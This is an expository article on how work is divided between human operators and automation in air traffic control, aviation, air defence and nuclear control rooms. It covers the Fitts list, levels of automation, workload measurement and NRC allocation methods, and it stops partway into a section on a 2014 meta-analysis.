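# How humans and autonomous systems divide safety-critical decisions, and how the split is measured

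## What it means to divide a decision between a person and a machine

People and machines now share many decisions on which lives depend. Software in air traffic control centres checks for aircraft on converging paths, airliners fly most of a route on autopilot, and a missile battery's computers can classify an incoming object before a soldier has looked at it. Since about 1950, researchers in human factors, the field of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with technical systems, have asked how designers should split such work. Later, they also asked how to measure the split once a system is running.

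An air traffic controller is watching two aircraft at the same altitude. A program projects their paths, finds that they will pass too close to each other in six minutes, and displays a proposed turn for one of them. The controller looks at the proposal for a few seconds and accepts it, and the aircraft turns. It is not obvious whether the controller or the program made the decision.

The controller made the decision in the sense that nothing would have happened without the click. But the program found the conflict and chose the turn from dozens of possible ones, and the controller may never have considered another. Four terms help describe this division more precisely. *Function allocation* is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. Here somebody, probably years earlier, assigned the search for conflicts to the program and the approval of turns to the controller.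 *Authority* is the power to carry out or stop an action, and in this version only the controller has it. *Role responsibility* is the duty for which an operator answers to others. If the aircraft collide, investigators will question the controller. *Causal responsibility* is the extent to which a party's actions influenced the outcome. Lawyers and philosophers have long used both concepts of responsibility, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied them to automated systems, where the two often differ.

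*Supervisory control* is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The controller in the example is not quite a supervisor in this sense, because every turn still waits for approval. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), describes how air defence crews became supervisors. Gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. Operators of the Patriot missile system instead manage a pool of resources while a computer makes parts of the engagement decision. Hawley and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, including air defence, nobody understands well what the supervisor's job is or how to train people for it.

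According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), designers have mostly allocated functions in one of three ways. The first is to compare people with machines and give each function to the better performer, as with the list of strengths that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. The second is to automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The third is to automate only where a machine costs less than an employee. Inagaki objects that the last two methods ignore the operator, who may not know which functions are theirs. Comparison is better, but a person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so after ten hours or under time pressure.

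### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote submersibles and their manipulators. Later writers mostly use a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | Division of the work |
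|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer proposes a single action |
| 5 | The computer carries out its proposal once the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries out its proposal unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
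| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer chooses and acts with no part for the person |

The example of the converging aircraft is level 5 if the controller's click sends the turn instruction to the aircraft, and level 4 if the controller has to read it out over the radio. If the controller is distracted and doesn't respond, the aircraft stays on course at level 5 but turns at level 6.

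*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a recent grouping that treats levels 1 to 4 as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial and 7 to 10 as high. It also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks a single scale is dangerous because it implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman instead uses separate axes for automation and human control, so a design can be high on both.

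A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, is an example of how much automation can vary between stages. It tracks nearby aircraft and detects collision threats without any help from the pilots, so the first two stages are almost fully automatic. At the third stage, it issues one instruction, such as to climb. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but may disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki therefore puts this stage at level 4. The system Inagaki describes cannot manoeuvre the aircraft, so the pilots carry out the last stage themselves.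 Inagaki also puts this stage at level 4, though level 1 seems at least as natural. The ten levels describe ways of choosing an action, and they fit the other stages only loosely.

Even at the first stage, designers can make decisions for the pilots. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once while the system holds back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet, because the designers decided that the pilots were better off not hearing it sooner. At the last stage, Inagaki suspects that aviation automates too little. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft hit the terrain. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that retracted the brake when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash.

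### Who changes the division, and when

In a fixed allocation, the designer permanently assigns each function to either the person or the machine. This rarely suits a whole flight. Pilots usually steer and manage altitude themselves during take-off, may give altitude to the automation in the climb, often let it handle both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

In *adaptable automation*, the human operator changes the division of tasks. Hawley and colleagues give the example of a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile. In *adaptive automation*, the system changes the division when a measured condition fixed in advance, called a *trigger*, is met. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an early trigger that Chu and Rouse tested in 1979. If the operator was controlling manually, the computer took over decisions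 as soon as one other task was waiting. If the autopilot was on, it took over once three were waiting.

Control sometimes passes between a person and a machine for reasons other than improving safety or spreading the work. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force them onto another runway, which lacks the equipment for it. The pilots then have to take back control in a hurry, over mountains.

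Researchers disagree about whether a machine should ever have the power to move the boundary. Gao and colleagues hold that final authority belongs with people however capable the machine becomes. Inagaki is less sure, and argues that only mathematical models, simulations and experiments can settle the question. Adaptable automation gives a busy person one more thing to decide, while adaptive automation can leave that person unsure who is doing what. Bainbridge compares the latter to a human team in which nobody has clearly allocated the responsibilities. People also do not always hand work over when a designer would expect it. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

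### Task load and workload

A trigger that counts waiting tasks responds to *task load*, the number of tasks given to an operator in a fixed time. Designers usually care about *workload*, the strain those tasks put on the operator, which also depends on skill and circumstances. Fifteen aircraft an hour is the same task load for a trainee and a twenty-year veteran, but a much heavier workload for the trainee.

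*Developing an Integrated Evaluation Model for Physician Comprehensive Workload*, a study of hospital doctors in China, notes that hours per week or patients per shift are simple to track but do not explain how the work affects the person doing it. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, gathered more than 500 articles on workload and found no universally accepted definition. They sort measures of workload into ratings, task performance and physiological signals.

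The most common workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Operators score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and a weighted average of these gives a figure out of 100. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of studies that used a computerised set of flight tasks, reports average scores of 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones across 19 articles. The ranges overlap, from 10 to 56 for the easy versions and 45 to 77 for the hard ones, so a score of 50 is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it and for what task. The review also found that differences in the rate of events accounted for 74% of the variation in scores on the hard tasks, but only 23% on the easy ones.

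People also rate their workload only after doing the work. In a rail-control simulation in *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance*, participants diverted trains for ten minutes, filled in the NASA-TLX, worked for another ten minutes and filled it in again. Each score covers ten minutes, so it doesn't show whether workload rose sharply for thirty seconds.

Researchers can also use performance measures to estimate workload without asking the operator. They can watch the main task for signs of decline, but a skilled operator may hold performance steady by trying harder, which hides the strain. Or they can add a *secondary task*, such as answering tones or doing sums, and treat poor results on it as a sign that the main job has used up the operator's capacity. But the secondary task adds to the workload, so few people would want one in a live control room. In the rail simulation,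 the experimenters used a second task, a paper worksheet, specifically to increase the load.

Researchers can record physiological signals from the heart, eyes or brain continuously without asking the person anything. However, these signals are not specific to workload, because time of day and stimulants also change a person's arousal. Longo and colleagues also cite clear differences between bodily responses to real and simulated tasks, so a trigger tuned in a laboratory may not work as well in real use. They recommend using all three classes of measure together and note that researchers seldom do.

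### Counting errors

Workload describes the person's state, not how well the person or the machine does the job. When the task is to spot something, the main measures of performance are two rates. Suppose ten pairs of aircraft are converging, of which four will come too close and six will pass safely. A program flags three of the four conflicts and two of the six harmless pairs. Its *true positive rate*, the share of real targets correctly flagged, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Neither rate is much use alone, since a program that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate but also a false positive rate of 100%.

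The rates do not measure how often a flag is right, which in the example is three times in five. If the same program checks 1,000 pairs, still with four real conflicts, it flags three of the conflicts and 332 of the 996 harmless pairs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The program is no worse than before, but the controller who checks its flags has a quite different job and a strong reason to stop looking closely.

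### What automation leaves to the person

Bainbridge is the standard source on what the operator's job becomes under automation. She drew her argument mostly from chemical plants and similar industries. It starts with designers who think the operator is unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it fails.

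Automation makes both duties harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant and their sense of its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to pick up that sense, but someone called to a sudden failure has no such time. A failure also requires unusual actions and more skill than average. On monitoring, she cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

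Her paper is a short review and argument with no new experiment, and some of the studies she cites favour automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concludes that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggests a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. The FAA's design standard *Automation* similarly requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at any level of automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are more sceptical of such remedies. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, they argue that the field's reliance on training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems it is meant to solve.

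### Three questions that look like one

"Who decided?" can mean whose task the decision was, who performed it, or whose action changed the outcome. Suppose the controller with the two aircraft receives 100 proposed turns in a week and accepts them all. Under the job description, approving the turns was the controller's task. The system's log shows who performed each step. The program found every conflict and chose every turn, and the controller clicked to accept each one.

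We cannot tell from the log whose action changed the outcome, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose one controller checked every proposal that week, found them all sound, and would have refused a bad one, while another approved them all without reading. Their logs are identical, and in both cases the outcome would have been the same if the program had acted alone. Over a year in which some proposals are bad, only the careful controller prevents accidents. Douer and Meyer therefore separate a person's responsibility for a known past event from their average contribution over the whole range of events a system may face, and they think designers need the average.

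An operator can have a large role in a decision and still contribute little to the outcome. The operator may lack the authority the role demands. An operator who has the authority may be unable to judge the machine's output, because all the information comes through the machine. Even an operator who has the authority and can judge the output may change few outcomes because of how the machine and the environment behave. The law may still hold such an operator fully responsible for an accident that he or she could not have prevented.

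## The 1951 air traffic control report and its list of human and machine strengths

In June 1950, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and nine other psychologists started work on a research plan for the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body that was developing equipment for navigation and air traffic control. Their main job was to set out which research on human operators was worth funding. That depended partly on what controllers would do in future, so they gave a chapter to that question. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) published the plan as *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The list that made the 84-page report famous takes up less than a page.

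The group imagined four systems. The first was fully automatic, and the second was automatic with people monitoring it. In the third, people performed certain critical functions and semi-automatic machinery did the rest. In the fourth, which was closest to the system of the time, people made most of the decisions with the help of better computers and displays. To choose among them, the group asked which tasks people did better and which machines did better.

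| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
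| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Inductive reasoning means forming a general principle from many observations, while deductive reasoning means working out what follows from rules already given.

Fitts and colleagues had measurements to support their entries on the senses and reaction times. The eye, for example, can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. In a 1947 experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in the air took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft after they were shown the instrument panel. Fitts and colleagues had no measurements for judgement, which they called a "nebulous ability", and they acknowledged that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They also limited the comparison to existing machines because they could not foresee what engineers would build.

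Some of the group's firmest advice is outside the list. They thought people were poor monitors and that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already divided the work in a similar way, with people moving the traffic along and mainly automatic machinery guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the supervising committee, warned in the foreword that readers might question this view. The group also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, so that operators would stay alert and keep up their skills.

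Fitts and colleagues were less sure how humans and machines compare when overloaded, and none of the eleven entries on their list covers load. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when informed people believed human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that this was a general rule. But they recommended testing systems until they broke down, because a system that does slightly better in light traffic may collapse in heavy traffic while another still handles some of it.

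### One task, three methods

Designers who follow the list literally give each function to the better performer. Inagaki, following a 1991 classification by William Rouse, calls this *comparison allocation*. The classification also includes *leftover allocation*, in which designers automate whatever they can, and *economic allocation*, in which they choose the cheaper option. We can apply all three to the search for conflicts between aircraft.

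Under comparison allocation, whether a controller or a program should search for conflicts depends on the traffic. A controller can judge one pair of aircraft about as well as a program can, but *n* aircraft make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty aircraft make 190. At two seconds a pair, checking them all takes more than six minutes, and two aircraft that were six minutes from a conflict would already have met. Controllers don't really check every pair this way, because they can dismiss most at a glance, for instance when the altitudes differ. Still, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, and the list counts both calculation and simultaneous work as machine strengths, so this method assigns the search to the program.

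But suppose a pilot has just asked over the radio to fly around a thunderstorm. The program is still projecting the old path, while the controller heard the request and knows the projection is wrong. A designer using comparison allocation would therefore split the task and leave the controller to correct the program's information about what pilots intend.

Under leftover allocation, the controller handles pilots' spoken requests only until software can turn them into data. The program then takes over that work too. The controller is left to deal with the occasional aircraft that the program cannot track, and otherwise to watch for program failures. Fitts and colleagues thought people did this kind of monitoring badly.

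Economic allocation can assign the same task to a machine at one site and a person at another, even if their abilities are the same at both sites. Suppose the program costs $500,000 a year to run at any site. At a busy centre it saves the work of ten controllers at $150,000 each, so it is worth buying. At a quiet airfield it saves the work of only one, so the search stays with the person.

That calculation leaves out collisions. If the program prevented one $500 million collision at the airfield every thousand years, it would save another $500,000 a year on average and become the cheaper choice. If it prevented one every two thousand years, the controller would still be cheaper. Nobody can measure a rate that low at a single airfield, so the choice depends on a guess about it.

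Fitts and colleagues thought that any fixed budget probably had one best combination of people and machines, but they also found that the new boards for tracking flights had a hidden cost. In most centres, the layout of these boards kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they learned little of the controller's job. The older boards had provided this training at no extra cost, and the government might now have to open special schools to replace it.

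None of the three methods allows the division of tasks to change during a shift. Inagaki traces adaptive automation partly to Rouse's frustration with this. In an Air Force project under way in 1974, researchers found situations in which a pilot and a computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Rouse asked why a task should belong permanently to one of them when either could often do it acceptably.

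### Objections to the comparison

The best-known objection came from Nehemiah Jordan in 1963. Jordan accepted the facts on such lists but thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines, because the two are complementary. He argued that the comparison requires describing a person's work in a machine's terms, and that once we can do that, we can generally build a machine that does the work better. Designers who follow this logic therefore remove the person from the system.

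Fitts came to a similar view. In a 1962 article, he called his effort to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" and argued that if we cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows how little we know about psychology. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), which defends the list, quotes the article.

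De Winter and Dodou reply that the list does not reduce people to machines, because it includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody can describe mechanically. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2011, because engineers can automate a task by training a system on examples, without describing how a person does it.

Hollnagel and Dekker make the related criticism that human engineering aimed from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines they worked with. This seems unfair to the 1951 group, because Viteles's foreword endorses the principle that "machines should be made for men" and criticises earlier psychologists for fitting people to equipment.

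Jordan's point about complementarity has lasted better. Thomas Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, suggested dropping the comparison and keeping the facts about what each does best. In the conflict search, the program can check 190 pairs and the controller knows about the thunderstorm, so it makes little sense to ask which is better at the whole task. Comparing them on smaller parts of the task doesn't solve the problem, because the parts depend on each other. The program's search is only as good as the flight paths it has, and somebody has to enter any changes to them.

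Keeping the program informed is a new job for the controller. Dekker and Woods (2002) base their objection on this kind of effect in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers cannot simply swap a machine for a person. With the program, a controller who used to scan the screen has to keep the program's data up to date, judge its alerts and, when it gives no alert, consider whether there is no conflict or just no data. None of this work existed when the designer compared human and machine strengths. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

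De Winter and Dodou object that theories of this kind are hard to test and do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. They also cite Gavan Lintern's view that engineers will not take seriously anyone who gives up on allocation. Dekker and Woods seem right about the effects of automation, but someone still has to decide, before anyone writes the software, whether it will search for conflicts. Their argument is a good reason to compare the controller's whole job before and after automation, but a weaker reason to stop allocating functions.

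In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues criticize levels of automation. They point out that function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and several newer approaches all rely on such levels to decide who does what. They would start instead from interdependence, or what the person and the machine need from each other. For example, two programs that each propose a single turn are both at level 4 of the ten-level scale. If only one of them also displays the projected paths, only that one gives the controller a way to check the proposal. A designer who looks only at the level would miss this difference, which is the one that matters most to the controller.

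The list also leaves out reasons for an allocation that have nothing to do with ability. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill describe one such reason, communication delay, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*. A radio signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so people on Earth cannot steer a rover directly. They send it a destination and it avoids obstacles itself, while scientists on Earth choose which targets to study. The rover might well do its own steering even if a person on the spot would drive better.

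### Defending the list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou treat the list as a scientific theory that explains and predicts the allocations designers make, and do not claim that it is a good design tool. They judge it by criteria such as simplicity, plausibility and how well it fits what designers have built. In existing systems, machines usually collect the data and run the automatic controls, while people diagnose problems, plan and decide, much as the list suggests. Later models take account of workload or allow tasks to move between people and machines, but de Winter and Dodou argue that many of them cover only narrow applications or have been tested only in laboratories. One model used a driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to set the time between dashboard messages.

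This explains why people still cite the list. It is less useful to someone designing a control room, because accurately predicting what designers do doesn't show that they do it well. The theory is also hard to refute, because de Winter and Dodou count cost as part of performance, along with speed, power and precision. If the quiet airfield kept its controller because the program was too expensive, that would count in the theory's favour, even though no entry on the list concerns cost.

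In the 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their manual skill, and that a controller could not take over in an emergency without knowing what the traffic had been doing just before it. Critics of the list have often presented these problems as later discoveries.

### Allocating by type of reasoning

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) presents an alternative for engineers with little training in how people work with machines. It starts from three types of behaviour that Jens Rasmussen described in 1983. *Skill-based* behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft steady. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a procedure, as when a pilot sees an engine warning light and looks up the steps in a manual. *Knowledge-based* behaviour uses a mental model to make a plan, and Cummings gives the example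 of the captain who decided in 2009 to land an airliner on the Hudson River. She adds *expertise*, the judgement people gain by using their knowledge in very different and uncertain conditions.

Applied to conflict detection, the scheme looks roughly like this. The examples are illustrations, and the advice is hers.

| Behaviour | Example in conflict detection | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Following aircraft positions on the screen | Automate, if the sensors are reliable |
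| Rule | Projecting two paths and applying the minimum separation | Consider automating, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Working out that a pilot will probably turn to avoid a storm | Use automation to organise and filter the data |
| Expertise | Managing the traffic when the radar fails and several aircraft divert | Rely on the person, with automation helping |

Uncertainty matters as much as the type of behaviour. It can come from the surroundings, the sensors, the software or the people. Before Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice made its sensors give the pilots false readings. Keeping an aircraft in steady flight is normally one of the easiest jobs to automate, but it became a problem for the pilots, who in Cummings's view lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope.

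On a calm day with good radar, the scheme leads to much the same division of work as comparison allocation. The program searches for conflicts and the controller corrects its picture of the traffic. The scheme's advantage is that it also specifies when this division should change. If a storm makes the projected paths unreliable, the controller should take a larger part in the search. A designer using leftover allocation might instead give that part to the program as soon as the software could attempt it.

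The same storm also brings more work, because pilots ask for new routes and aircraft bunch together in the remaining clear air. The scheme would therefore give the controller more to do when there is least time to do it. Cummings recognises the problem and tells designers to ask how people can make up for weak sensors or reasoning without becoming overloaded. But she sets no threshold for high uncertainty and stresses that the types of behaviour have no sharp boundaries. Two designers could also classify the same step differently, because projecting two paths is rule-based for a trainee but may be closer to a skill for a veteran. If automation takes all the routine work, it is also unclear where future experts will get the experience the scheme relies on.

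Cummings has some evidence that people and machines do better together. In one study, an operator who coached a highly automated team of search robots got results up to 50% better than the automation alone. She also cites a 2005 chess competition in which two novices with three computers beat both a specialised chess computer and grandmasters who each had one computer to help them. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner can add little. The benefit of a team depends on the machine's abilities, so it needs to be checked again when those abilities change.

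### What has changed since 1951

By 2011, de Winter and Dodou accepted that some entries on the list were perhaps no longer valid. Computers could beat people at face recognition in some circumstances, machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning, and statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. Three years later, Cummings still considered knowledge-based reasoning and expertise beyond computers for the time being. She cited an image-recognition system whose accuracy of only 15.8% had counted as a breakthrough, but that evidence is now far out of date.

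Most of the human strengths on the list no longer hold as general claims against the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. These systems recognise speech, faces and objects at or above human level on many tasks, and language models can draw on more written material than anyone could read in a lifetime. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but modern AI systems get most of their abilities by generalising from examples. AI agents can also improvise by revising a plan when a step fails. Detectors that register single photons overturned the entry on faint light and sound without AI.

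Judgement is harder to assess. Fitts and colleagues thought people had it because they could recall similar experiences and apply them to slightly different cases. Machines can now do something like this too, so the original reason for listing judgement as a human strength no longer holds. But that doesn't show whether a particular system's judgement is good enough for a particular control room.

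Fitts and colleagues gave routine work to machines partly because machines responded so uniformly. A language model, however, may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a designer cannot assume that its responses will be uniform.

Designers can still apply comparison allocation after all these changes by updating the list and comparing again. But as machines improve, more of the tasks go to the program and the person is left to watch it, so the method comes to resemble leftover allocation. The group's advice about monitoring and active work is then more useful than their list, because it depends on human attention, which has not changed since 1951. A list of abilities also cannot settle who should have authority or role responsibility. People may reasonably want a controller to answer for the separation of aircraft even if a program is better at finding conflicts.

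Sheridan observed in 2002 that designers need data from the particular context to use the list, and that these data were mostly unavailable. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 1951 group had already called for a research programme to produce the human performance data needed to compare people with machines. This was the first of the group's nine research objectives, and it included finding out how much controllers differ from one another at the same task.

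## Nuclear control rooms: allocation as a licensing requirement

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States must justify to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, how it divides work between people and machines. Most designers of other systems do not have to justify this division to anyone outside the project. A plant's safety analysis often relies on operators to take particular actions in time, such as opening a valve within ten minutes of an alarm. If the operators cannot do this, the analysis overstates the plant's safety.

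Studies found that poor control rooms, procedures and training contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and to later accidents. Federal regulations now require control rooms to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check applications against its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012). The document is guidance rather than law, and its twelve elements range from the make-up of the design team to the monitoring of operators once the plant is running.

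### From a safety goal to a simulator

The applicant starts by listing the plant's functions. The designers break two top-level goals, protecting the public and generating power, into functions, processes, systems and finally components. One branch runs from protecting the public to removing heat from the reactor, and then to "feed and bleed", a process in which pumps add cool water while valves let out hot water or steam. The branch continues to the pressure relief system and ends at a single relief valve. The designers can describe the upper levels without deciding who or what will do the work.

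They then analyse each high-level function by writing down its purpose and what would indicate that it is needed, available, running, succeeding and ready to stop. For emergency cooling, falling pressure might indicate that cooling is needed, flow in the pipes might indicate that the pumps are running, and a recovering water level might indicate that the cooling is succeeding. Whoever or whatever controls the cooling will need this information.

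Next, the designers assign each function to one of five levels of automation:

| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| Manual control | People do everything |
| Shared operation | Automation does some parts and people do the others |
| Operation by consent | Automation takes over when people direct it to, and they supervise it closely |
| Operation by exception | Automation works alone except in predefined situations that require a person |
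| Fully automatic | Automation does everything |

The applicant has to give a technical reason for each allocation. If something must happen within seconds of a pump stopping, operators are unlikely to notice and respond fast enough, so the designers should probably automate it. They should leave a function with people if it needs human knowledge and judgement, or if people would otherwise get bored or lose track of the plant. The second reason is close to Bainbridge's argument about what automation leaves to the operator. Successful experience at earlier plants is also an acceptable reason, and cost can count too.

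The NRC also expects designers to consider the total work they have assigned to people, including monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Assignments that are reasonable individually may together be too much for one operator. Designers therefore break the functions into tasks, group the tasks into jobs and check the workload of each job. They keep the analysis up to date until the plant closes, because a later change to one system can affect an operator's ability to run another.

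Finally, the applicant tests the complete design with operators in a simulator. The people who run the test must never have worked on the design. The participants should be similar to those who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, and the applicant should not pick its best crews or reuse people from earlier evaluations. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. The simulator should match the real control room, including its noise and lighting.

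Crews of minimum, normal and maximum size then work through normal operations and accidents, including some more severe than the plant is designed to withstand. The applicant measures the plant's behavior, the crew's task performance and workload, and *situation awareness*, which is how closely the operators' understanding of the plant matches its actual condition. For each measure, the applicant must state what counts as acceptable and whether a poor result would fail the design or only help explain a problem.

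A test like this can expose a bad design, but it cannot show that serious mistakes are rare. If crews complete 20 difficult runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a design with that rate would get through all 20 runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

### Price's matrix and emergency cooling

NUREG-0711 lists reasons for an allocation but has no formula for weighing them. In *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) consider an older report for the NRC to be by far the most detailed guidance. That report, *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), proposed a decision matrix that later writers usually credit to H. E. Price, citing his 1985 article.

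Pulliam and colleagues objected to the assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. People and machines can both sort objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many conflicting values. The designer therefore estimates human and machine performance separately and plots the function on a chart with one axis for each.

| Expected performance | Allocation |
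|---|---|
| Only the machine is acceptable | Machine |
| Only the person is acceptable | Person |
| Neither is acceptable | Redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Both are acceptable and one is much better | The better performer |
| Both are acceptable and about equal | Decide on cost, workers' preferences or experience with proven designs |

Unlike Fitts's list, the matrix includes functions that neither humans nor machines should perform as designed. Designers can also use the last row to decide when to stop comparing abilities and consider other options.

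We can apply the matrix to emergency cooling. Pulliam and colleagues give no numbers, so the scores below are invented. They are out of 100, and anything below 40 is unacceptable. One side counts as much better if its score is at least 1.5 times the other's.

| Part of emergency cooling | Person | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting it after a large pipe breaks | 10 | 90 | Machine |
| Starting it during a slow leak | 75 | 85 | Either |
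| Deciding when to stop it | 70 | 35 | Person |

After a large break, the reactor loses water too fast for a person to diagnose the problem and respond. During a slow leak, operators have time to diagnose it, so the designer can choose between operators and automation on grounds other than speed. Stopping the pumps too soon could let the fuel overheat, and somebody has to judge whether the instruments are right.

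That last human score of 70 may be too high. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because a misleading reading suggested there was too much water in the system.

A small change in the scores can also alter the result. If operators score 55 rather than 75 on the slow leak, the machine's score is more than 1.5 times theirs and the matrix favours automation.

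The matrix is only one part of the procedure. In *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam describe cases that designers should settle before comparing performance. Automation is mandatory if the law requires it, if the place is too dangerous for people, or if people could not react in time. Human control may be mandatory if the task involves making strategies or deciding what matters. After the provisional allocation, the designers test whether a person could do the resulting job and would find it acceptable.

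Pulliam and colleagues add that when designers automate a function, they must also keep the operator informed about it. Suppose a small leak begins in a system where an automatic device keeps the coolant at a set level by adding water from a reserve. The operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and then try to add water from the reserve, which is already empty. A display of the reserve level would help, but Pulliam and colleagues, like the 1951 group, think people are poor monitors, so they also want the operator's job to require using that information regularly.

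### The missing data

Price did not think designers could get good scores for methods like this. He wrote in the 1985 article that allocation methods presumed large quantities of human performance data that could be adjusted to each new design. "Such data do not now exist," he added, "and they probably never will." Jamieson and Skraaning quote the passage in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

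Pulliam and colleagues had explained part of the problem two years earlier. Researchers had measured physical tasks, such as typing and steering, because they could see what people did. But a control room operator spends most of the time comparing readings, diagnosing faults and predicting what the plant will do next. The only visible action may be pressing a button, and researchers can learn little about the operator's reasoning from it.

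They therefore relied on expert judgement. A team including a human factors specialist and a control engineer estimates each function's place on the matrix and records its reasons. The record makes the decision easier to review, but two competent teams could still disagree about the slow leak and have no measurements to settle it. There were also few precedents. In a study for the US Department of Defense, Price and Pulliam's company could not find one project that had allocated functions systematically for a whole system, even though the department's own rules required function allocation.

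A crew runs a reactor, so even good data on individual operators would be incomplete. Joe and colleagues argue that most allocation methods leave out trust, communication and leadership, which can make a crew perform better or worse than expected from its members' abilities. Automating a task can also remove a conversation that kept two operators aware of each other's work. Joe and colleagues do not offer a way to score these effects, so a designer who accepts their criticism still has to find the effects in the simulator.

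### Does more automation hurt when it fails?

Designers could work with less data on each task if experiments supported a general rule. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for one in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine does more within a stage of the task or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action.

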